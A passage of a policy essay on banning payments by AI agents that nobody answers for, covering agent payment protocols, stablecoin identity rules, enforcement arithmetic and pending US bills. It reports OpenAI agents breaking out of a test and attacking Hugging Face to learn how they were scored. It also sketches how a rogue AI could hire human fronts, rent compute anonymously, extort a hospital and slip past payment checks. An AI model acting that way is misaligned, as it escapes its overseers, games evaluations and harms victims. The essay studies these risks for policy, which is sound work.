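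4. The agent signs the final purchase. The merchant and the business supplying the payment details each check it against the shopper's limits.

The merchant gets evidence that someone approved the purchase, but may not learn who. To protect the shopper's privacy, the agent must show only the parts of the mandate that the check requires. The merchant may also rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the shopper's signature, and then the provider may be the only one who knows who the shopper is. PayPal says that accountability under AP2 rests with real-world entities such as the user, merchant or card issuer, not with the agent.

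AP2 also lets a merchant or its payment processor add a signal for the card issuer that an agent is involved. The signal is optional, so the issuer cannot assume that a payment without one came from a human. The current specification does not cover purchases in which one agent passes its authority to another. If a shopper's AI agent hired a second agent to book a hotel, for example, AP2 does not define how the second agent could prove whom it was acting for.

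The least revealing of these systems is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published in 2025. It is named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". An agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment and sends the request again. A service called a facilitator verifies the payment, and the server releases the data. *Pay for services with x402*, from the documentation for Coinbase's blockchain Base, says any agent with money in its wallet can pay without an account, an earlier relationship or a human's approval.

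The verification confirms that the payment is valid but doesn't identify who sent it. The x402 specification lists payment formats, verification, settlement and protection against reusing old payments among its subjects, but no identity check. The seller sees a wallet address. AP2's developers have published a sample that combines an x402 payment with a mandate, so x402 can carry more information if both sides want it.

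| Payment method | What the seller learns | Who may know the person |
|---|---|---|
| Card, with Visa's protocol | That Visa approved the agent, and some customer details if the shopper agrees | The card issuer |
| AP2 | That a user or a trusted provider authorized the purchase | The agent provider, or the business supplying the payment details |
| x402, from a wallet held at an exchange | A wallet address | The exchange |
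| x402, from a wallet the agent holds itself | A wallet address | Possibly nobody |

Other systems are competing with these. Klungness and colleagues mention a protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, and Mastercard has its own plans. Banks and payment companies are still testing "know your agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business Kinexys and the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust.

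A ban on unidentified agents would change little for card payments, because a bank already knows the cardholder. It would mainly affect stablecoin payments.

### Whom stablecoin issuers would have to identify

The United States is writing identity rules for stablecoins under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law that treats approved issuers as financial institutions. Two 2026 proposals are relevant to AI agents.

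FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (April 2026) would require stablecoin issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions, and to obey orders from courts and federal agencies to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. An issuer could use these powers to enforce a ban, but only after someone had worked out which wallets belonged to unidentified agents.

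The June proposal from FinCEN and four banking regulators, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), would require an issuer to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. A company would give the date it was formed and a physical address, not a post office box. The issuer would then have to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closed.

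A customer is a "person" who opens an account directly with the issuer. FinCEN's existing definition of a person covers individuals, companies, trusts, estates and anything else with legal personality. The definition does not cover AI agents, so an agent could become a customer only by posing as a person or entity that it does cover.

The proposal's treatment of groups that are not legal persons, such as civic clubs, offers a useful model for agents. The individual who opens an account for such a group is the customer. A similar rule for AI would put a human name on any account opened for an agent, although the law would still have to define that person's responsibilities.

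The issuer of a stablecoin would not check later holders. Suppose an exchange buys $1 million in tokens from an issuer and sells $500 of them to a woman, who sends them to an agent's own wallet. The agent spends them on a server. The issuer has to identify the exchange but not the woman, the agent or the server company. Redeeming tokens for dollars directly with the issuer could create an account and trigger a check, but the agent can spend the tokens without redeeming them.

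FinCEN and the banking regulators left this gap deliberately. The software that records token transfers does not collect the information needed to identify anyone, and the regulators thought that a duty to identify every user in the world would be "nearly impossible" to carry out and might cripple the industry. They asked for comments on that judgement and on whether to extend any of the checks to later holders.

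Exchanges may not fill the gap, because their duties are lighter than those of banks. FinCEN explains that money transmitters, a category that includes many exchanges, must have procedures for verifying customers but do not need the full identification programme that banks have. They must collect identifying details for transfers over $3,000, but payments by agents are often far smaller. Spark's *x402*, a page from a payments company, reports that Coinbase had counted 165 million x402 transactions by April 2026, worth roughly $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each on average.

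Traders Union's *U.S. regulators propose stablecoin customer-ID rule under GENIUS Act* reported that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was concerned that the rules did not do enough about crime involving later holders. In August, PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reported that regulators wanted the rules to cover firms that deal with later holders and have their own customers. Covering those firms would help with an agent whose wallet is at an exchange, but not with one that holds its own wallet.

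Comments closed on 21 August, and it appears that no final identity rule had been issued by early December. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a final stablecoin rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The law firm Troutman (2026) expects the final identity rule in 2027 and says it would initially cover roughly 50 issuers. They would have 12 months to comply, so the checks might not be compulsory until 2028.

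### What officials have said about agents

The June proposal's definitions of account and customer do not mention AI agents. At a hearing on 2 September, however, members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need payment systems that run around the clock and that software can control.

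PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes two related problems that financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised in November: how to keep institutions accountable for the agents they deploy, and how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

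Both problems concern agents with an institution or a customer behind them. Solving them would help with a ban by making honest agents easier to identify, since an agent with no credentials would then look more unusual. But the officials did not propose banning payments to agents with nobody behind them.

### Hard cases

The ban would not cover a shopper's assistant that pays with a saved card, because the card issuer can trace the cardholder. This holds even if the assistant buys the wrong thing, like the agent in Denton's example that bought eggs without asking. Whether the shopper authorized the purchase is a separate question. Klungness and colleagues say it is unclear whether giving an agent access to a bank account counts as authorization under US consumer law, or what follows if the agent disobeys its instructions. A ban should not depend on the answer, because then every disputed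 purchase could count as a payment by an unidentified agent.

Payments between two firms' agents are harder to classify. Suppose a hotel chain's agent pays a weather company's agent three cents for a forecast, and both firms would willingly accept responsibility for their agents. If the hotel chain keeps its wallet at an exchange that has checked its identity, the ban does not apply. If the chain holds the wallet itself, others in the transaction may be unable to trace the wallet to the chain, in which case the ban would cover a harmless payment.

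The chain could solve this by attaching a signed statement that it is responsible for the agent. The weather company would need to do the same, because the buyer sees only the address receiving the money. Software would have to check both statements, since no one will review a three-cent sale by hand.

A correct identity check can become out of date when the owner dies. For example, a man might die and leave an agent with $5,000 in its own wallet and instructions to keep a website running. The law could hold his estate responsible for the agent, but his executors may not know the agent exists or have the key to its wallet. MiniMax's figures suggest that running a model costs $168 a week, so $5,000 could keep the agent running for more than six months.

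Expiry dates on a shopper's advance permission would help. AP2 recommends that this permission last no longer than the task requires, and a ban could make such limits compulsory. The dead man's agent would then soon lose its authority to pay any seller that asks for a mandate, though it could still buy from sellers that don't.

An owner who is alive but has lost control of an agent could report the loss, as people report stolen cards. A stablecoin issuer could then freeze any of its coins in the agent's wallet. If the report ended the owner's responsibility for later payments, the agent would count as unidentified from then on, and businesses that had been warned would have to refuse its money.

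An agent might also earn money through a human front. Suppose a man opens an account on a freelancing website in his own name, submits translations written by an agent that someone else released, and forwards 80% of the fees to the agent's wallet. His customers are paying an identified person and have no reason to suspect that the money goes to an agent. The ban should apply to the money he forwards, because he, unlike his customers, knows where it goes. It should not apply if he runs the agent himself and accepts responsibility for it, since he is then a freelancer using a tool.

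The front may not know that he is working for an AI either. An agent could hire him by email under a human name, and he might think his employer was a small company abroad. Prosecutors would have to show that he knew he was paying an AI or had ignored clear signs of it.

A company that rents out computing power to an anonymous account may see only an email address, a payment and a running program, so a rogue AI could look the same as a person who values privacy. The company would have no practical way to comply with a ban that applied only to agents. A duty to identify every customer would be simple to follow, but it would in effect be a general rule on renting computing power, since most of the customers affected would be human.

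A legislature could limit that duty to large rentals, but one model in Air and colleagues' self-copying tests ran on a single data-centre chip. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover many small businesses and researchers.

Ransom demands by AI agents are best left to ransom rules, because victims cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. A British manufacturer outside the planned ransom ban could lawfully pay a human gang that is not under sanctions. Under an agent ban that covered extortion, the same payment would be illegal if the extortionist was an AI with nobody behind it. Excluding extortion from the agent ban would let a rogue AI collect from victims who may lawfully pay, but a government could close this gap by widening the ransom ban.

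### Fifty thousand payments stopped by mistake

Even a good definition is hard to apply if the agents it covers are rare. In an invented example, agents make 10 million payments a day, about 20 times x402's average rate up to April 2026, and 100 of those payments come from agents that nobody is responsible for. An automatic check that catches 95% of the 100 and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest would stop about 50,000 other payments a day to catch 95.

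| | Payments a day | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agents nobody answers for | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| From all other agents | 9,999,900 | About 50,000 | About 9,949,900 |

The check would stop about 526 legitimate payments for every payment it stopped correctly. To make only 95 mistakes a day, it could wrongly stop only about one legitimate payment in 105,000, instead of one in 200. In the earlier example, a bank looking for ransoms made 111 mistakes for each ransom it caught. That ratio was lower because ransoms were ten times as common there as unidentified agents are here.

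The five payments that get through also matter more than their number suggests, because an agent that fails can try again from a new wallet. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the agent would need 20 attempts on average, which software could make in minutes. Real attempts would not be so independent. A check that recognized a consistent pattern in the agent's behaviour could stop it every time, while an agent that learned from its failures might need fewer attempts.

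A business could reduce the harm by asking for proof of who is responsible for the agent before refusing a payment. If the owners of 98% of the wrongly stopped agents could supply it, legitimate payments refused would fall from 50,000 to 1,000 a day. The business would still refuse more than ten legitimate payments for every correct refusal, and the other 49,000 would arrive late. A delay would hardly matter for a pair of shoes but could ruin a purchase that an agent has to complete in seconds.

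Makers of wallet software could run the check if they kept the power to pause payments, but Klungness and colleagues warn that such control may bring a company under US money transmission law, which can require a licence in every state where it operates. A tool that only carries out its user's instructions is more likely to escape those requirements. Wallet makers therefore have a legal reason to avoid the power they would need to enforce a ban.

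A ransomware victim does not need such a check because it already knows that the payment is a ransom. The victim may break the law by paying, but it will not block thousands of legitimate payments while trying to comply.

The people most likely to know that a payee is an AI agent are those who release agents, lose control of them or knowingly forward their money. A duty on these people would be much closer to a ransom ban, because they could obey it without guessing whether a stranger is an agent. But it would not cover an agent whose developer is unknown and which has no human helper.

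To reach that agent, governments could require identification for whole classes of payment, whether a person or an AI makes them. Sellers and exchanges would then only have to check that the information was there. The threshold would be hard to set. A $3,000 threshold, the amount at which American money transmitters must already collect details, would let an agent buy more than 17 weeks of computing at $168 a week in one anonymous payment. A $100 threshold would stop it from buying a full week anonymously in one payment, but it could still pay $24 each day.

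## Would a ban on agent payments meet the same resistance?

A ransom ban stops people from making a payment they hate but think will save them. A ban on payments to or from unidentified AI agents would mostly stop ordinary sales that both sides want, so it would hurt different people, who would object for different reasons.

| | Ransom paid to a gang | Ordinary trade with an unidentified agent |
|---|---|---|
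| Who pays | The victim, or someone acting for it | The agent's customer, or the agent itself |
| Pressure to pay | A deadline, with systems locked or files stolen | None beyond the wish to buy |
| What the payer knows | That the payment is a ransom | Often nothing about who or what is on the other side |
| Number of similar lawful payments | Few: FinCEN counted 4,194 ransomware incidents in three years | Many: about half a million agent payments a day through x402 alone, up to April 2026 |
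| Who loses from a ban | Victims who cannot recover, and their insurers | Sellers, payment firms and businesses that rely on agents |
| Who would enforce it | Regulators and police, against a known victim | Banks, exchanges and computing hosts, against an unknown party |

### Who would object

Judging by the table, resistance would come less from victims and more from businesses. Victims were never the main organized opponents of ransom bans, however. When the British government consulted on its ban, public bodies and infrastructure operators supported it more than other respondents did. The sustained lobbying came from insurers and banks, whose most persuasive example was a hospital with locked records. Similar firms would probably lobby against an agent ban, but without an example like the hospital to support their case.

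The dispute over American identity rules for stablecoins gives some idea of what they would argue instead. In August 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2026), told regulators that stablecoin issuers should have to identify only their direct customers. The firm manages more than $9.8 billion for cryptocurrency investments and backs companies that issue stablecoins.

a16z's legal argument is that Congress required issuers to identify "account holders", which does not include everyone who later receives a token. Its practical argument uses the regulators' estimate of about 50 issuers with an average of 1,000 direct customers each, compared with hundreds of millions of users worldwide. If 200 million people use the tokens, the checks would cover one in 4,000 of them. a16z treats this gap as a reason not to extend the checks, but a ban on agent payments would have to close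 it.

Some of a16z's other requests would widen the gap. It wants issuers to be able to redeem tokens for an occasional visitor without opening an account, as a bank might cash a cashier's check. It also wants regulators to declare that holding one's own wallet is not in itself a sign of higher risk. Both requests are reasonable for human customers, but a ban on unidentified agents would mainly affect self-held wallets. The letter doesn't mention AI agents, but a16z accepts that freezing and blocking could extend to later holders where feasible. It might therefore accept freezing a rogue AI's tokens while opposing any duty to identify the holders of other tokens.

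American banks have also resisted new rules, but more mildly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarizes a two-day meeting of banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates in late 2025. The association concluded that changes to the law were unlikely soon and "may be unnecessary". It suggested that industry consider private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Card networks already have such rules, and voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires.

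A card network could require every agent to have a known owner, but its rules apply only to those who use the network. The association expects some agents to move to newer payment systems for lower prices, and a rogue AI could do the same to avoid identification.

Banks might benefit from a law that covered everyone. They already identify their customers, so the new costs would fall mostly on competitors that don't. The association also expects customers to turn to their banks when an agent makes a costly mistake, and a clear rule on who is responsible for agents would settle some of the resulting disputes. Companies that sell identity checks would gain too. Businesses would therefore be divided, with stablecoin firms and sellers to anonymous wallets likely to resist most.

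Resistance to a ban would also grow as more businesses came to depend on agent payments, so a ban would be easier to pass early. People at the association's meeting largely agreed that few agent payment tools were in use, but x402's volume suggests that this soon changed.

Privacy is a more serious objection here than it is for ransomware. A government ID can reveal a person's name, address, date of birth and photograph, and a16z warns that stores of such records become "honeypots" for criminals. It recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. An agent could use one to prove to a shop that a verified person is responsible for it without revealing who. Somebody would still have to keep the owner's name so that a court could find the owner if the agent caused harm, and a16z accepts that these proofs may not suit every identity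 check. An agent ban would also raise a problem that a16z does not discuss, because an agent may make hundreds of small payments a day, and a record linking them to its owner could reveal what that person reads, buys and worries about.

### Objections that lose force

The argument that some victims cannot recover without paying has little force against a ban on ordinary agent payments. A customer who discovers that a translator is an unidentified agent can hire another translator, and a hosting company that turns an agent away loses a sale. The worst harm would probably come to businesses when a payment check blocked their own agents by mistake.

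Exceptions would also be easier to handle under a ban on agent payments. Under a ransom ban, officials would have to decide before a deadline whether enough lives are in danger to let a hospital pay, and letting it pay rewards the gang that attacked it. The owner of an honest agent would not need an exception, because the agent's payments become lawful once the owner accepts responsibility and attaches proof.

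Critics of ransom bans say penalties punish victims a second time. A ban on agent payments that penalized only businesses that skipped the checks would largely avoid this. An owner who loses control of an agent is the hard case, because reporting the loss could invite lawsuits over whatever the agent did. The law could protect these reports, as Australia protects reports of ransom payments.

A ban on agent payments would make purchases fail whether or not the agent knew about the law, whereas a ransom ban has to influence criminals who may not know that it covers their victim. The government would therefore not need a secret list of covered companies like Britain's.

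Insurers would have less reason to object too, since a refused sale to an agent would rarely cost them anything.

### Objections that gain force

Banks already complain that they cannot recognize ransom payments, but the victim knows and could tell them. In a sale to an unidentified agent, the seller, the bank and the exchange may all not know that an AI is involved. A ban on unidentified agents would depend on identity checks, and a16z notes in its letter that criminals now produce nearly perfect false papers and use AI-generated images and video to get past such checks.

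Banned agent payments would be harder to uncover than banned ransom payments. A company that secretly pays a ransom has accounts, managers and perhaps a response firm, any of which could reveal the payment. A rogue AI that holds its own wallet has none of these, and the seller may believe that the customer was a person.

Displacement is a bigger problem for a ban on agent payments than for a ransom ban, because it can defeat the ban's purpose. If a British ransom ban drives a gang to foreign victims, Britain suffers fewer attacks, but a rogue AI driven to rent servers in another country can still attack Britain from there. Countries that want protection from rogue AIs would therefore depend much more on other countries' laws.

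Small sellers would have a stronger complaint about cost. Payments through x402 averaged about 30 cents, so a five-cent check on the agent would take a sixth of the average payment. Sellers could reduce the cost by checking an agent once and accepting the same signed statement for later purchases. That would save money on regular customers but not on an agent that buys a single weather forecast.

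### When the agent is the extortionist

Suppose a rogue AI breaks into a hospital's network, locks its records and demands $400,000 within 72 hours. The hospital is in the same position as if a human gang had attacked it, so all the objections to ransom bans apply.

Paying a harmful AI would be more dangerous than paying a human attacker, because a single ransom could keep the AI running for decades. This strengthens the case for a ban, but it also means the ban would work only if almost every victim obeyed it, including those with the most to lose.

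Compensation could make the losses from refusing to pay easier to bear. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, one of three main AI safety proposals in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a separate draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A hospital that refused to pay could then try to recover its losses from a company with money, an option that victims of foreign gangs rarely have. But someone would first have to trace the model to its developer, and the money would arrive long after the 72 hours.

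Another proposal covers only extortion on a huge scale. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model that commits extortion without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. If ransoms of $400,000 each were the only loss, the agent would have to collect more than 2,500 in a single incident.

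### Which rule could pass

Governments have more choices than a general ban. Besides a register of agents' wallets, Denton suggests limiting how much agents can spend or what they can buy, flagging unusual payments, and giving officials power in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations. He would consider giving central banks emergency powers over threats to financial stability and having consumer regulators oversee the register. A single new authority could also do all of it.

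Five rules seem possible. The ratings below are judgements based on the ransomware record and on what the industry has said so far.

| Rule | Likely resistance | Effect on a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries report suspicious agent payments | Low | Indirect: helps investigators find it |
| Software checks each payment in advance | Moderate to high | Blocks purchases from unregistered wallets where sellers use the check |
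| Public bodies may not trade with unidentified agents | Low | Very small |
| Computing hosts must identify customers | High among hosts and their anonymous customers | Large in countries that enforce it |
| General ban | Highest | Also limits its income and its ability to hire people |

Reporting is the easiest option to adopt. Australia chose it for ransom payments when a ban seemed premature, and American financial firms already report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. The difficulty would be the number of reports. In the earlier invented example, an automatic check wrongly flagged about 50,000 payments a day. If those payments were reported instead of refused, no sales would be lost, but spending ten minutes on each report would require more than 1,000 investigators working eight hours a day. A government could require reports only for larger payments, or start with owners who know they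 have lost control of an agent.

Britain dropped advance notice of ransom payments, probably in part because officials could not review them fast enough. Software could do a simpler check almost instantly. Before a sale, a server company's system could check a register for whether the buyer's wallet has an accountable owner, then complete or refuse the sale. But software could not provide everything that made human review attractive, such as offering a victim help and discussing alternatives. The check would also require a register that does not yet exist.

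People could still review the unusual cases, as Denton's flagging proposal implies. If agents made 10 million payments a day and one in 10,000 went to a person, reviewers would have 1,000 cases a day. Those payments would have to wait for review, and a rogue AI could try to avoid this by making its purchases look ordinary.

A ban on paying AI agents that covered only public bodies, like the British and American ransom bans, would probably pass easily and achieve very little. Those governments started with public bodies partly because they are easy to control, but public bodies are also frequent victims of ransom attacks, whereas a rogue AI has no particular need to trade with a city council.

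Computing hosts are a better target because a rogue AI that does not steal computing power has to rent it. A host could check every customer's identity without working out which ones were agents. Requiring these checks would anger people who rent servers anonymously for good reasons, and it would not stop an AI that breaks into machines or finds a host abroad. Still, the requirement would bind far fewer businesses than a general ban, and those businesses can shut down a server as well as refuse payment. Denton's idea of restricting what agents buy could support it, for example by blocking unregistered wallets from paying for computing power.

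Congress also seems more willing to regulate a small group of companies. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act focused on developers of the most powerful models and did not directly cover most businesses that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). That approach would fit a rule for large hosts but not a general ban, which could apply to any shop or website that accepts payments from software.

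### From crisis to rule

Even popular measures can take years. The rules on ransom payments followed serious attacks, but slowly.

| Attack | What followed | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Congress passed a reporting law in March 2022, but the duty is still not in force | 66 months by early December 2026 |
| Medibank, October 2022 | Australia's reporting duty took effect in May 2025 | 31 months |
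| London pathology service, June 2024 | Britain announced a targeted ban in December 2026 but has not passed it | 30 months |

These times are rough guides, because each policy had several causes. The British government, for example, cited the pathology attack as evidence of harm, but it was one of many attacks. The time is easiest to account for in the American case, where Congress passed its law ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack and federal officials have spent the other 56 months on the details.

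AI agents' results in Air and colleagues' self-copying tests jumped within nine months, so a rule that takes 31 months to arrive could apply to agents several generations newer than the ones that prompted it.

A frightening incident might speed up action, especially if officials already had the necessary powers. In September 2021, four months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, OFAC strengthened its ransom advisory and sanctioned the exchange SUEX under existing law. Stablecoin issuers can already freeze tokens. If investigators knew which wallet a dangerous agent was using and had legal grounds to act, they might cut off that money within days. A requirement to identify every agent's owner could still take years.

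### What Congress did after the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 was a partial test. OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

Legislators reacted within days. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act that month, Congresswoman Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (press release, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). On 23 July two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would also let the Department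 of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

In August, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act because of the attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In his September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and favoured independent monitors inside AI companies.

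The bills proved much harder to pass than to write. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

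Three main proposals remained in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act. None is law.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act places duties on developers but not on payment firms (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers of the largest models would have to publish safety plans and undergo audits. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. But an order to the developer would not stop a copy running on someone else's machine.

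One duty it would impose could still help cut off payments to rogue AIs. Developers would have to tell a new Commerce Department official if they lost control of a model. Banks and exchanges lack such a warning when a rogue AI opens a wallet. The summary does not describe a way to pass the warning to them, but Congress could add one without creating a general ban.

Another provision in the July version makes these emergency orders the only way federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court might have to decide whether freezing an agent's money counts as restricting the model. If it does, the Treasury could find it harder to act quickly.

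The other two proposals are stricter with developers. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A November outline also includes safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

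Payment limits are not among the main features that Hashim and colleagues compare. States have also focused on developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

Financial regulators and the House Financial Services Committee came somewhat closer by asking about agents' identity and permissions, but none of them appears to have proposed stopping payments to or from agents that no one is responsible for.

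This is weak evidence that legislators would reject a ban on agent payments. The Hugging Face attack did not depend on money, so containment and shutdown were the obvious remedies. A case in which an agent extorted a hospital and used the ransom to rent servers would be a much better test of legislators' interest in payments.

The 2026 response also gives mixed evidence on speed. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it as quickly as it passed the ransomware reporting law after Colonial Pipeline, those measures would take effect in November 2028, 28 months after the 2026 attack and only three months faster than Australia.

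The executive branch can act sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But an order to a few easily found AI companies is much simpler than a rule for every business that might sell something to an agent.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were also able to introduce their bill in July, in the week of the breakout, partly because they had circulated a draft the month before. No similar draft on agent payments appears to exist, so legislators who wanted a bill after an attack would have to start by defining an agent payment.
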